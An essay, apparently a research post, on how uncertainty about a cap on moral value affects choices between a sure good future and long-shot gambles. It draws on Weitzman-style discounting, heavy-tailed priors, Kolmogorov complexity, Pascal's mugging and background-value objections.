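Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the disagreement in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* by noting that a dollar is worth more to people in some possible futures than in others. If the rate of return is high, future people will be rich, and an extra dollar will do little for them.

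The model assumes that the true rate becomes known just after the decision and then lasts forever, and that people save the optimal amount given that rate. Saving is optimal when a dollar today is worth as much to people as the e^(rt) dollars it would grow into after t years at rate r. If we weight each possible rate by its probability and by how much a dollar is worth to people at that rate, we get the same effective rate whether we convert everything into dollars today or into dollars at the future date. This effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate as the future date gets more distant.

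Suppose people in Gollier's example have logarithmic utility. If the market returns 5%, people in 200 years will be about 17,000 times richer than if it returns nothing, and an extra dollar will be worth 1/17,000 as much to them. The market's $17,000 payoff in the rich future is therefore worth no more to people there than $1 would be to people in the poor future. The project pays $7.30 in both futures, which is worth a lot in the poor one and almost nothing in the rich one. On average it is 3.7 times as good as the market, the same factor as in the present-value calculation. Weitzman's original formula is exactly right for logarithmic utility, because the amount people consume today then doesn't depend on the rate.

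In *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Freeman (2010) likewise defends the present-value method, showing that the future-value method can reject projects that increase expected utility.

Gollier and Weitzman could compare dollars across futures because the same utility function applied in all of them. A person who is unsure about the cap is unsure about the utility function itself, so the case for using equal slopes to put caps on a common scale has to rest on other arguments.

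### Forecasts and moral judgements

A discount rate also combines several things, and only some of them resemble a moral theory. Economists often break it down with the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, which gives future wellbeing less weight because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, also called relative risk aversion. With δ = 0, η = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and a permanent benefit of $1 a year is worth $50 today. This value is finite because future people are expected to be richer. Their wellbeing still counts in full, so the total value of wellbeing has no cap. A discount rate may also include an adjustment for the risk of a particular project, which doesn't imply a limit on value either.

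Freeman and Groom argue that the right way to average depends on what the answers in Weitzman's survey meant. If they were ethical views, asking more economists would only measure the disagreement more precisely, and Weitzman's average is defensible, though contentious. If they were forecasts of the same future interest rate, each new forecast would help to locate it. For n independent and unbiased forecasts whose errors have variance σ², the effective rate over H years is approximately

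R(H) = average forecast − σ²H/(2n)

With 2,160 forecasts, the last term is almost zero. Economists read the same papers, so their errors are correlated. But even if the survey contained no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

The difference matters to anyone who treats a survey as a set of credences, because a wide spread of answers doesn't by itself mean that someone who has seen them all should be equally uncertain.

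In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked experts for each part of the discount rate separately. They contacted 627 experts who had published relevant articles in leading economics journals, and 180 gave a rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose a rate between zero and 0.1%. The median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1%, the standard deviation 1.47% and the highest answer 8%.

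This is closer than Weitzman's survey to uncertainty about a moral cap. A rate of 0.1% caps the value of a constant level of wellbeing at 1,000 years' worth, and a rate of zero sets no cap, which is the linear view. If you gave each of the 180 answers equal credence, the average value would have no limit, because you would have some credence in zero. Even without that credence, the answers are spread widely enough to remove the limit. Their standard deviation is larger than their mean, so a gamma distribution with this mean and standard deviation has k below 1 (k = 0.56). A million years of constant wellbeing would then be worth about 8,800 years, compared with 91 at the mean rate.

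Pure time preference can also be partly an empirical matter. In an earlier version, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) mention a popular argument that the rate should reflect the chance of society collapsing. Someone who chooses 0.1% for that reason may think future wellbeing matters as much as ours, if anyone is there to have it. They also note that in a hundred years we will know how interest rates and growth turned out, but may still disagree about δ and η.

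The experts' answers about η ranged from 0 to 5, with a mean of 1.35. The median and the most common answer were both 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, on the border between bounded and unbounded functions. These answers are about how much extra consumption is worth as people get richer, not about whether the wellbeing of more and more people adds up without limit.

### Planners who might change their minds

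Even when the disagreement is moral, the long-run discount rate need not be the lowest one proposed. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, considers planners who accept that their moral views may change, and who care about the future partly as their future selves would judge it. Such planners agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, even if their current moral views differ.

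An earlier version, Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, explains this with two camps. Each camp values the future by adding this year's wellbeing to a discounted mixture of both camps' valuations from next year on. Those valuations contain further mixtures, so the two camps' discount factors blend more with each year. If both camps give the two views equal weight, the long-run discount factor is the average of the two camps' factors. It approaches the more patient camp's factor only as the weight on the other view approaches zero.

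Suppose that one camp doesn't discount at all and the other discounts by 3% a year. If neither expected to change its view, the first would value a permanent stream of benefits at infinity and the second at 33 years' worth. Now suppose each camp allows a 2.5% chance every year of adopting the other's view, or about one change in 40 years. Millner's equations then give 106 years' worth for the first camp and 66 for the second. The total is finite even for a person who currently doesn't discount. In the kind of average that *Gamma Discounting* uses, any credence in a permanent zero rate would make the total infinite.

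*Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (Jaakkola and Millner, 2020) finds that the same assumption of one change every 40 years shrinks the range of recommended carbon costs by a factor of 4.6.

Millner's planners get a finite total because, however patient their current view is, a less patient one will probably replace it. But the correct theory about the cap doesn't change as the number of star systems grows. If the cap is 10^30 for the first star system, it is 10^30 for every later one, so a person who is unsure about the cap is in the same position as Weitzman's planner, who faces an unknown but permanent discount rate.

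## Where credences about the cap could come from

When Weitzman averaged over discount rates, he fitted a curve to 2,160 answers. A person who is unsure about the cap on value has much less evidence. They may have intuitions about good futures, or only a sense that the cap could be almost anything, and it isn't obvious what tail either supports.

### Intuitions about good futures

People who believe in a low cap usually do so because a flourishing solar system seems nearly as good as things could get. Forethought gives two reasons to distrust this thought. First, people imagining an ideal society may not register scale, because a society that never spreads beyond its own star can lack most of the possible good without any of its members feeling the loss. Second, something like the hedonic treadmill may apply, where someone thinks life would be almost perfect if they had X, gets X, and then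 notices how much better life could still be. People in the common-sense utopia might likewise raise their idea of the best possible future. Someone who expects to revise their estimate upwards as they get closer should arguably revise it now.

Suppose the intuition is good evidence anyway. Say the person who began with an even spread over caps from 1 to 10^100 would be certain to have the intuition if the cap were below 100, but would have only a one in a thousand chance of having it if the cap were higher. By Bayes' rule, the intuition raises their credence in a cap below 100 from 2% to 95%. But they still have 3.7% credence in a cap above 10^22, so their V(10^22) is about 4 × 10^20. A one in 10^20 chance of the best feasible future would still outweigh the sure utopia.

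The intuition has so little effect because people would react to a scenario in the same way whether the cap was 10^30 or 10^40. It therefore lowers the credence in every very high cap by the same factor, which leaves the tail index unchanged. For the utopia to be mostly great, the credence in caps above 10^22 must be at most about one in 10^22, and no human judgement about an imagined society is nearly that reliable.

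One could instead treat the intuition as a judgment about the gamble itself. Someone who feels sure that, all things considered, they should refuse a 60% chance of the best future is making a claim about V, not about any single theory. They can then work backwards to the credences and scale that would produce such a V. This is coherent, but it takes the choice as given, so it can't help anyone who wanted to use their credences to decide what to choose.

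People who accept a cap because of the St Petersburg gamble have even less basis for estimating how high the cap is. The paradox gives them a reason to think value has some upper limit, but no reason to put that limit at 100 instead of 10^100.

### Not knowing the order of magnitude

If nothing favours one height for the cap over another, it seems natural to give every order of magnitude the same credence. Statisticians have a more careful version, on which someone who knows nothing about a quantity should have the same credences whatever unit they measure it in. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that only densities of the form s^(−k) meet this condition, and that all of them are improper, meaning that their total is infinite, so they can't be credences as they stand.

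The even spread is the case k = 1. It needs both a top end and a bottom end, but the result depends almost entirely on the top end. Each spread in the table starts at a cap of 1.

| Top end of the spread | Credence in a cap above 10^22 | Expected cap | Utopia's share of the best future's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 21 | 5% |
| 10^10 | 0 | 4 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 10^30 | 27% | 1.4 × 10^28 | 3.6 × 10^−22 |
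| 10^1000 | 98% | 4 × 10^996 | 1.0 × 10^−22 |

Adding a zero to the top end multiplies the expected cap by nearly ten. As the top end rises, the credence that the cap is above any particular level approaches 1, and V approaches the linear view. Extending the spread downwards as well makes little difference to the choices V recommends. If the spread runs from 10^(−N) to 10^N, the credence in a cap above any fixed level approaches one half as N grows, so V approaches x/2, which leads to the same choices as x. Trying to assume nothing about the cap therefore leads someone to choose as if they were sure there isn't one.

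If k is above 1, setting a lowest possible cap is enough to make the total finite, and the result is a power law with α = k − 1. Indifference to units therefore supports using a power law but doesn't fix the value of α, which determines whether the expected cap is finite.

Someone who doesn't want to set a largest possible cap must let their credence fall as the number of zeros rises. Suppose every possible cap is a power of ten. The expected cap is then finite only if the credence in n zeros eventually stays below 10^(−n), so that each extra zero makes a cap roughly ten times less credible. That is a steep decline for someone who doesn't know the cap's order of magnitude. A slower decline would be a credence of 1/2 in one zero, 1/6 in two, 1/12 in three and, in general, 1/(n(n + 1)) in n. Someone with these credences has only 4% credence in a cap above 10^22, but their expected cap is infinite.

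### Not knowing the tail

A person might settle on a power law but be unsure of its tail index, α. If they average over several values of α, the lowest one dominates the average at large enough caps, just as the lowest discount rate dominates in the far future in Weitzman's result, which *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) extends. Because x^(−α) equals e^(−α ln x), α acts as a discount rate, with the logarithm of the cap in place of time.

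In the earlier example, with 99% credence in α = 2 and 1% in α = 1, the heavier tail supplies 91% of the credence in caps above 1,000 and almost all of it in caps above a million. Weitzman (2013), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, similarly concludes that the worse the disaster under consideration, the more seriously a decision-maker should take the fatter of the possible tails.

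Uncertainty about α also raises the expected cap when every candidate α is safely above 1. If α is certainly 1.5, the expected cap is 3. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9, the expected cap is about 6.6, because the lower α raises it far more than the higher α lowers it. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) proves this in general and applies it to deaths in war, where the historical records are poor. The average number of deaths is finite even though α is about one half, because no war can kill more people than exist, but caps on value have no such limit.

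Even certainty that α is above 1 doesn't guarantee a finite overall expected cap. Suppose someone spreads their credence in α evenly between 1 and 3. Each value gives a finite expected cap, α/(α − 1), but these expected values grow without limit as α approaches 1, and their average is infinite. So the overall expected cap can be infinite even if someone is certain that it is finite on every hypothesis about the tail, just as V can be unbounded even if they are certain that every theory has a cap. The effect is again tiny at reachable scales, with V(10^22) at about 3.6. Taleb's main example keeps the average finite by using a lognormal distribution for α, which puts very little probability just above the minimum.

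Forethought remarks that mere uncertainty about a fat tail produces a fat-tailed expectation, which applies to mixtures where at least one candidate distribution is fat-tailed. Weitzman's 2009 argument produces a fat tail from candidates that are all thin-tailed. In his main example, consumption growth up to some distant date follows a bell curve, and people must estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. As growth gets worse, the worth of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially while the probabilities fall only like a power, so the expected worth of a sure unit of future consumption is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes this expectation finite.

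The argument also applies to someone whose credence about the number of zeros in the cap follows a bell curve. In the earlier example, the curve had a centre of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, and the expected cap was about 2 × 10^13. Suppose the person is also unsure of the standard deviation, and this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a t distribution with the same centre and scale and ten degrees of freedom. Their expected cap then becomes infinite, and their credence in a cap above 10^22 rises from about one in 8 billion to one in 23,000.

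Economists have resisted Weitzman's conclusion, but one of their replies doesn't help here. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* argues that it makes little sense for the worth of an extra unit to rise without limit, and that once we bound it, its expected value is finite even if the tail is fat. With equal slopes, that bound is already in place, because no theory about the cap values a star system at more than 1, but the total still grows without limit.

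Climate scientists can also look for evidence about how hot the planet might get. Weitzman drew on 22 published studies of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, and ancient climates provide another check. But it is hard to say what would count as an observation of a cap on moral value.

### Simpler caps

A person without evidence might use Occam's razor and give simpler hypotheses more credence. A standard way to make this exact uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(n) of a whole number n is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints n and stops. The programs must mark their own ends so that the numbers 2^(−K(n)) have a finite sum and we can rescale them into credences. A cap that takes one more bit to describe then gets half as much credence.

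This rule penalises complicated numbers, but many enormous numbers are simple. A program for 10^100 is shorter than a program for most 22-digit numbers, which have no pattern and need about 73 bits to write out. A program for 10 to the power 10^100 is only slightly longer.

As a result, S(x) falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. To see why, take any such function f that never rises, and let N(k) be the first number at which f is below 2^(−k).

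- A program can find N(k) by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. It needs a fixed number of bits for the search and about 2 log₂ k bits to specify k, so the credence in a cap of N(k) is at least c/k² for some positive constant c.
- Now take any x from N(k − 1) up to just below N(k). Since f has already dropped below 2^(−(k−1)) there, f(x) is below that too. But S(x) is at least c/k², because a cap of N(k) is higher than x.
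- As k grows, 2^(−(k−1)) halves at every step while c/k² falls much more gently. Beyond some point, S(x) is therefore always larger than f(x).

Choosing f(x) = 1/x shows that the expected cap is infinite. Choosing functions that decrease more slowly shows that V eventually exceeds x^0.99, and the same holds for any other exponent below 1. V still eventually falls below every rising straight line.

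Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, treats the same fact in reverse, asking how high one must go before the remaining total is less than 2^(−n). This height grows faster than any computable function of n, like the "busy beaver" numbers that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, which give the largest output a program of a given size can produce before it stops. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) notes that, up to a constant factor, no computable list of credences has a heavier tail than this one.

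The rule is much less informative about the futures within reach. K depends on the programming language, and switching languages can multiply the credence in a given cap by a constant that may be very large. Switching can't make the expected cap finite, but it can greatly change V(10^22).

It is also unclear why simplicity should guide our credences about caps. In science, simple hypotheses make predictions that can be tested, but no prediction distinguishes a cap of 10^100 from a cap of 10^99. The linear view also has the simplest description of all, since x is shorter than min(x, C) for any C. Someone who trusts simplicity enough to rank caps by it therefore needs a strong separate reason for giving the linear view no credence.

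### Bounded utility and de Blanc's theorem

Priors of this sort already cause problems for agents with unbounded utility. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent in an unknown environment. The agent's probabilities for the computable hypotheses that fit its observations all stay above some positive computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge exactly when the utility function is bounded. For the unbounded case, de Blanc constructs hypotheses whose payoffs grow as fast as busy beaver numbers, which is faster than their probabilities can shrink. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum then have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

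de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly, and lists some ways out. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer could calculate. Utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives, for instance, is unbounded but has finite expectations. The simplest remedy, de Blanc suggests, may be a bounded utility function.

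Uncertainty about the bound can undo this remedy. Suppose someone accepts the advice but doesn't know which bound to adopt, and gives simpler bounds more credence. Assuming equal slopes, their V is unbounded and eventually exceeds the square root of x, a computable function, so it meets the condition in de Blanc's 2007 proof. If they also use a simplicity prior for how much good the world might contain, their expected values diverge again.

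### Thin tails by decision

Some people propose choosing credences that keep expectations finite. The proposal comes from discussions of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to use magical powers to do astronomical harm unless you hand over your wallet. Since you can't be certain that the threat is empty, a large enough threat seems to justify paying. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the problem, describes a prior that gives about a one in 10^n chance that anyone will have the power to affect 10^n people, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

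Applied to caps, the same penalty would give a credence of about one in 10^n that the cap is above 10^n. This is the power law with α = 1, for which the expected cap is still infinite. The penalty has to be a little steeper to keep V bounded.

Critics call such priors dogmatic. They object that beliefs should come before decisions, and that becoming extremely confident that a claim is false because one dislikes its implications is motivated reasoning. A prior that gives zero credence to caps above some level is especially hard to defend, because no argument could ever raise that credence.

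One defender of dogmatic priors, writing on an online forum, replies that all learning rests on a similar assumption. If you begin with equal credence in every sequence of 100 coin tosses, then after 99 heads your credence in another head is still one half. Learning from experience therefore requires favouring some patterns from the start, and the only reason to favour them is that learning would otherwise be impossible. On this view, a dogmatic prior is justified in the same way, because decisions would be impossible without it, and if it turns out to be wrong, we had no hope of deciding well anyway.

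The comparison raises a problem for caps because the standard formal version of Occam's razor produces exactly the tails that the dogmatist wants to exclude. A person with an infinite expected cap can still compare any two available options, since each has a finite value for them.

A better defence is to admit that choosing a tail is partly an ethical choice. *Methodologies of Uncertainty* argues that, in climate economics, the same normative reasons apply to choosing a discount rate and choosing a probability distribution, so we can't assess the arguments for one without considering the other. With caps the two are even harder to separate, because only the product of credence and scale affects what a person does. Someone who stipulates a thin tail could say that they are choosing a V they find acceptable. They would then need to defend that V, and calling it a credence would not help support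 it.

Stipulating a cutoff also leaves a large number in place of the infinite one. Weitzman kept his model finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor, which he tied to how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. With one plausible figure for that amount, the floor is 1% of present consumption, and with a figure ten times higher, it is 0.1%. The model's result depends heavily on the floor, and he concluded that only strong prior knowledge of a limit on the damage would really solve the problem.

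### Why behaviour can't settle it

If all the caps are at least 1, studying what people choose can't reveal the tail. Every choice anyone has ever made involved less than one star system's worth of good, and capped-linear theories agree exactly about such choices. A person with α = 2 and a person with α = 1/2 would therefore have behaved identically throughout history.

Theories that level off smoothly do bend a little at small scales. On the exponential theories, how sharply V bends near zero depends on the average of 1/C. A cap of 10 contributes 0.1 times its credence to this average, while a cap of 10^22 contributes almost nothing. Even with very precise measurements, we would therefore learn about low caps but hardly anything about the tail. We can ask hypothetical questions about larger scales, but the answers are the same intuitions about enormous numbers as before.

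### Whether there is anything to be unsure of

All of this assumes there is a right answer about the cap. A moral anti-realist, who thinks no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, may object that there isn't one. If value is a matter of what we care about, then a person's caring either levels off somewhere or it doesn't, and there is no further fact for credences over possible caps to be about.

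The usual reply is that people can be wrong or unsure about their own values. On one anti-realist account, calling something good means roughly that you would choose it if you had more time to think and knew more of the relevant facts. You can be unsure what you would choose then, just as you can be unsure how you'd vote after hearing all the evidence. A 10% credence in a cap above 10^22 would then be a 10% credence that you would endorse such a cap after reflection.

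This reply gives the credences something to be about, but reflection might not lead to a definite answer. Someone's attitudes may not distinguish a cap of 10^30 from a cap of 10^40, however long they think. It would then be indeterminate which cap they accept, and it isn't clear that they should average over the candidates as if one of them were correct.

The reply may also make the average bounded again. A human brain has finitely many possible states, so if reflection means thinking for longer with roughly the brain one has, a person could end up endorsing only finitely many caps. V could not exceed the highest of these. But that limit could be as large as any number a brain can describe, including 10 to the power 10^100, so it would never affect a decision for a person with much credence in caps near the top of the list.

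## Uncertainty about how much value already exists

So far, x has started from zero, which assumes that the universe contains no value before our descendants add any. But billions of people have already lived, and there may be happy beings in other galaxies. Even someone who knows the cap may therefore not know how close the world already is to it. This is uncertainty about a fact, whereas uncertainty about the cap is uncertainty about which theory of value is right. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) calls the factual kind "background uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about how much value the world contains independently of the present choice.

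### Ancient Egypt

If a theory caps the total value of happy lives, whenever and wherever people live them, then each new happy life adds less the more there have been. An altruist who accepts such a theory would apparently have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding what risks to take today. This is called the Egyptology objection, after a similar argument in population ethics. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) argues that theories which avoid fanaticism (roughly, recklessness) make rankings depend on remote events that our choices don't affect, including those in ancient Egypt. The *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper states the principle at stake, Background Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should still be at least as good after we add the same fixed outcome to both.

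In an online discussion of the objection, one participant imagined an immortal altruist who lived in ancient Egypt and refused to trade a sure good for a long shot. It would be odd if the altruist's success then changed which risks are worth taking today, since the Egyptians' happiness is now in the past. The participant hoped for a bounded value function whose returns diminish "proportionately", so that a happy past would shrink the value of every present option by the same factor. Another participant replied that rescaling a value function never changes a choice. Some bounded functions do diminish proportionately, but most don't.

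### One cap, three curves

Let B be the value that already exists, measured in star systems' worth. If v is the value function, adding x more star systems produces a gain of v(B + x) − v(B). For the smooth theory C(1 − e^(−x/C)), the gain is

e^(−B/C) × C(1 − e^(−x/C))

This is the original function multiplied by a constant, so a known B, however large, doesn't change any choice between gambles on x, and Background Independence holds. Among continuous value functions that always increase with the amount of good, only exponential and linear ones have this property for every value of B.

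The constant still matters when we compare x with something outside the capped total. If B is ten times the cap, an extra star system is worth about 1/22,000 of what it would be worth in an empty universe. A promise whose importance doesn't depend on B would therefore matter about 22,000 times as much, relative to a star system, as it would in an empty universe.

Another bounded theory, Cx/(C + x), reaches half its cap at x = C and then levels off more slowly. Here the gain is

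C²x/((C + B)(C + B + x))

We can rewrite this as (C/(C + B))² times (C + B)x/((C + B) + x), where the second factor is the original function with C + B in place of C. So when B is large, each extra star system is worth very little, but the gain stays nearly proportional to x until x gets close to C + B. With a cap of 100 and B = 10^30, trade-offs between futures of up to 10^22 star systems are almost exactly the same under this theory as under the linear view.

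The table shows the value added by the common-sense utopia (one star system) as a share of the value added by the best feasible future (10^22 star systems), when value is capped at 100. As before, this share is also the minimum chance of the best future that would justify giving up the sure utopia.

| Existing value, B | Capped-linear | C(1 − e^(−x/C)) | Cx/(C + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
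| 50 | 2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | nothing adds value | 1% | 0.09% |
| 10^22 | nothing adds value | 1% | 2 × 10^−22 |
| 10^30 | nothing adds value | 1% | 10^−22 |

The three theories have the same implications in an empty universe but completely different ones in a full universe. Someone who accepts the capped-linear theory needs to study ancient Egypt to estimate how much of the cap remains, at least if past value might have used up much of it.

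The exponential theory passes the Egypt test, but if the total can fall below zero, its formula makes bad outcomes exponentially worse as they grow. An S-shaped function with upper and lower limits avoids this, but then B matters again. Participants in the online discussion asked whether a happy world would make someone with such a function respond differently to Pascal's mugger, and it would. Suppose v is 100 × tanh(x/100), and a mugger demands one unit of good and threatens unlimited harm. If the total is now 0, you should refuse unless there is at least a 1% chance that the threat is real and that complying would prevent the harm. If the total is 300, you should comply even if that chance is only about 1 in 20,000, because giving up a unit barely lowers v, and v could fall about twice as far.

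### Why this can't remove the limit

Being uncertain about how much value already exists (B) means averaging over copies of one curve shifted sideways. If the total is never negative, every value on that curve lies between 0 and C, so no future can add more than C, whatever B is. The expected gain therefore stays below C, even if the expected value of B is infinite. Uncertainty about the cap is different because it means averaging over copies of a curve stretched to different heights, and that average can grow without limit.

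We aren't free to rescale a single theory for each possible B, even though doing so could give an unlimited average. With the theory Cx/(C + x), if we made the next star system worth the same for every possible B, the gains would level off at C + B, and the average of these limits would be infinite if the expected B were infinite. But the theory already determines how much a star system is worth in a full universe compared with an empty one, so someone who accepts it can compare a gamble that succeeds only if the universe is full with one that succeeds only if it is empty. We had to choose a common scale for different caps because no single theory contained the comparison.

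### Payoffs that depend on what already exists

Under the exponential theory, uncertainty about B, the value that already exists, doesn't change how our options rank if B is independent of what they achieve. Every option's expected gain is then multiplied by the same factor, the average of e^(−B/C). But the factor can differ between options that succeed in different circumstances, and this can change their ranking.

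Beckstead and Thomas use such a case to show that every timid view depends on distant events in strange ways. We can put numbers on their argument using the exponential theory with a cap of 100. Suppose a distant galaxy that we can't affect has a 50% chance of containing 2,800 star systems' worth of good, and otherwise nothing of value exists. You can choose between two long shots:

- The first creates 2,800 star systems' worth of good with a probability of half in a trillion, and only if the distant galaxy is empty.
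- The second creates a trillion times as much good with a trillion times the probability, and pays off exactly when the distant galaxy is full.

Under the theory, the first option is better, although the second seems obviously better. When the galaxy is full, further good counts for only e^(−28) as much, which is less than one in a trillion. The expected gain is therefore about 5 × 10^−11 from the first option and 3.5 × 10^−11 from the second.

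Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest dependence on distant events might be acceptable, but object to how extreme it is here. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds their argument instructive but unpersuasive, and questions the separability principle it relies on, under which we should ignore whatever our options leave unchanged. What already exists can also cause problems for an unbounded theory. If B has the probabilities of a St Petersburg gamble, the average total on the linear view is infinite whatever we do. We can fix this by subtracting B in each possible case before averaging. The same fix came up in the online discussion of bounded theories, but it changes nothing there because the averages were already finite.

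Beckstead and Thomas also describe a less artificial case, called "Lingering doubt". The people of Utopia have good records of a long and happy history, but their historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. One policy gives a modest benefit to everyone alive if the records are true. A second gives a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the records are fake. On a bounded view the second policy can be better, because if the records are true, the world is already so close to the cap that nothing adds much.

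Suppose eight billion people are alive, recorded history is worth 20 times the cap, and there is a 0.1% chance that the records are fake and the past was worth nothing overall. On the exponential theory, a small benefit counts for about one 485-millionth as much if the records are true as it does if they are fake. So the second policy is better if it helps more than about 16,500 people. Avoiding recklessness was supposed to stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions, but here a conspiracy theory with a 0.1% chance of being true dominates the decision.

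The theory Cx/(C + x) gives a more sensible answer. If the records are true, it reduces the value of a benefit only 441-fold, so the second policy would have to help 2.3 times as many people as the first. The choice of curve therefore involves a trade-off, because a known past has no effect under the exponential but does under this slower curve, which is much less sensitive to doubts about the past than the exponential can be. The exponential's sensitivity to such doubts can be extreme.

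### Is a cap on the whole universe linear in practice?

Forethought argues that a cap on the value of the universe as a whole makes little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of alien civilisations, so even humanity as a whole can change the universe's total value only slightly. Strictly concave functions, whose slope keeps falling, are approximately linear over small changes. Someone who values the universe in this capped way should therefore choose almost as if value were linear.

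This is right for Cx/(C + x) if B is known to be large enough, but not for the exponential theory. A smooth curve looks straight if we hold B fixed and make x small, but Forethought holds x fixed at what humanity could achieve and makes B large, which moves us to another part of the curve. The curve looks straight there only if x is small compared with the scale on which it bends. For the exponential theory, that scale is C for every B. With a cap of 100 and B = 10^30, humanity could add only a hundred-millionth of what already exists, but that is still 10^20 times the cap. The hyperbolic tangent, C × tanh(x/C), behaves the same way. When B is large, its gain is proportional to 1 − e^(−2x/C), which levels off even sooner than the gain under the exponential theory with the same cap.

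Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, offer some support for the general idea. They prove that several theories which don't simply add up wellbeing rank populations as if they did once a large enough population exists that our choices leave unchanged. For average utilitarianism, suppose N people exist with average welfare c, and we add n people with welfare w. The average changes by

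n(w − c)/(N + n)

This is the second bounded theory again, which levels off on the scale of N. They prove a similar result for variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less value than the last and the total stays below a limit.

These theorems compare outcomes that are certain. The exponential theory ranks totals that are certain exactly as the linear view does and differs only on gambles, so the theorems don't show that it becomes linear in how it treats gambles. How large the existing population must be also depends on which populations we compare.

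They also find an exception, a view that gives each person less weight than the next worse-off person. Suppose each step up in rank reduces the weight by 1%, and we can add either two people at welfare 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. If 100 people already live at welfare 100, the second option is better. If 1,200 do, the first is better, because the person at 1,000 ranks so high that their welfare hardly counts. As the existing population grows, this view moves towards giving the worst-off absolute priority, rather than towards adding up everyone's welfare.

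It is hard to estimate how much value already exists. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 10^11 humans have ever lived and, conservatively, that 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. Most of these vertebrates were small animals with short lives, and their average welfare was probably close to zero and possibly negative. A large B in our units would therefore have to come from elsewhere. The observable universe contains about 2 trillion galaxies, a hundred times the 20 billion that Forethought considers reachable. If the rest contained as much good per galaxy as we could create in the reachable ones, B would be about 10^24. On the theory Cx/(C + x) with a cap of 100, the last star system we could add would then be worth 98% as much as the first. If only one galaxy in 10,000 contained that much good, the last star system would be worth about a ten-thousandth as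 much as the first.

Even for this theory, it isn't enough that B is probably large. When B is far above the cap, the value of an extra star system falls with the square of B, so possibilities in which little exists affect the average far more. Suppose someone accepts a cap of 100 and thinks there is a 99% chance that B is 10^30 and a 1% chance that nothing else of value exists. The best future adds 100 if the universe is otherwise empty and about 10^−34 if it is full. The empty case supplies almost all of the expected gain, so this person would give up the sure utopia only for at least a 1% chance of the best future, just as if they were certain that B was zero. Similarly, if an infinite B puts the world at its cap, nothing we do there adds value, so only the finite possibilities affect our choices.

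Forethought's claim is therefore safe only if the cap is far above what humanity could add, or if the curve levels off slowly and B is almost certainly not small.

### Capping only humanity's difference

One could keep a low cap relevant in a universe already full of value by applying it only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill compares humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, what happens inside the bubble matters regardless of how many other bubbles there are. Aliens then make no difference to what we should do, but the ancient Egyptians could still make a difference because they are part of humanity, unless we count only what people do from now on.

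The main objection is that capping the difference can favour an option that gives the world a worse set of chances. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of total value, and a higher probability of reaching some level. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give an example in which a fair coin determines both what exists anyway and what each option achieves. With their bonus set at 1, the total value of the world is:

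| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Even option | 20 | 10 |
| Lopsided option | 10 | 21 |

The even option gives equal chances of a world worth 10 or 20, and the lopsided option gives equal chances of a world worth 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer the lopsided option. But the even option adds 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while the lopsided one adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. If we cap the value an option can add at 10, the even option has an expected value of 10 and the lopsided one has an expected value of 5. Raising the 21 to a trillion wouldn't change this, because anything above 10 counts as 10.

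Any strictly increasing function of the world's total value, including the exponential theory's, avoids this mistake. The exponential theory recommends the same choices as an exponential cap on the difference unless B and the payoffs vary together, as they do with this coin.

*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One, called statewise sorting, ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best before subtracting, so it no longer matters which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, the even option 10 and 20, and the lopsided option 10 and 21. The differences are 10 and 10 for the even option and 10 and 11 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided option now wins under any strictly increasing value function. A dominating option always wins under this method, because it is at least as good at every rank and better at some. But the sorted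 differences no longer describe what anyone achieves, since the lopsided option still changes nothing on heads.

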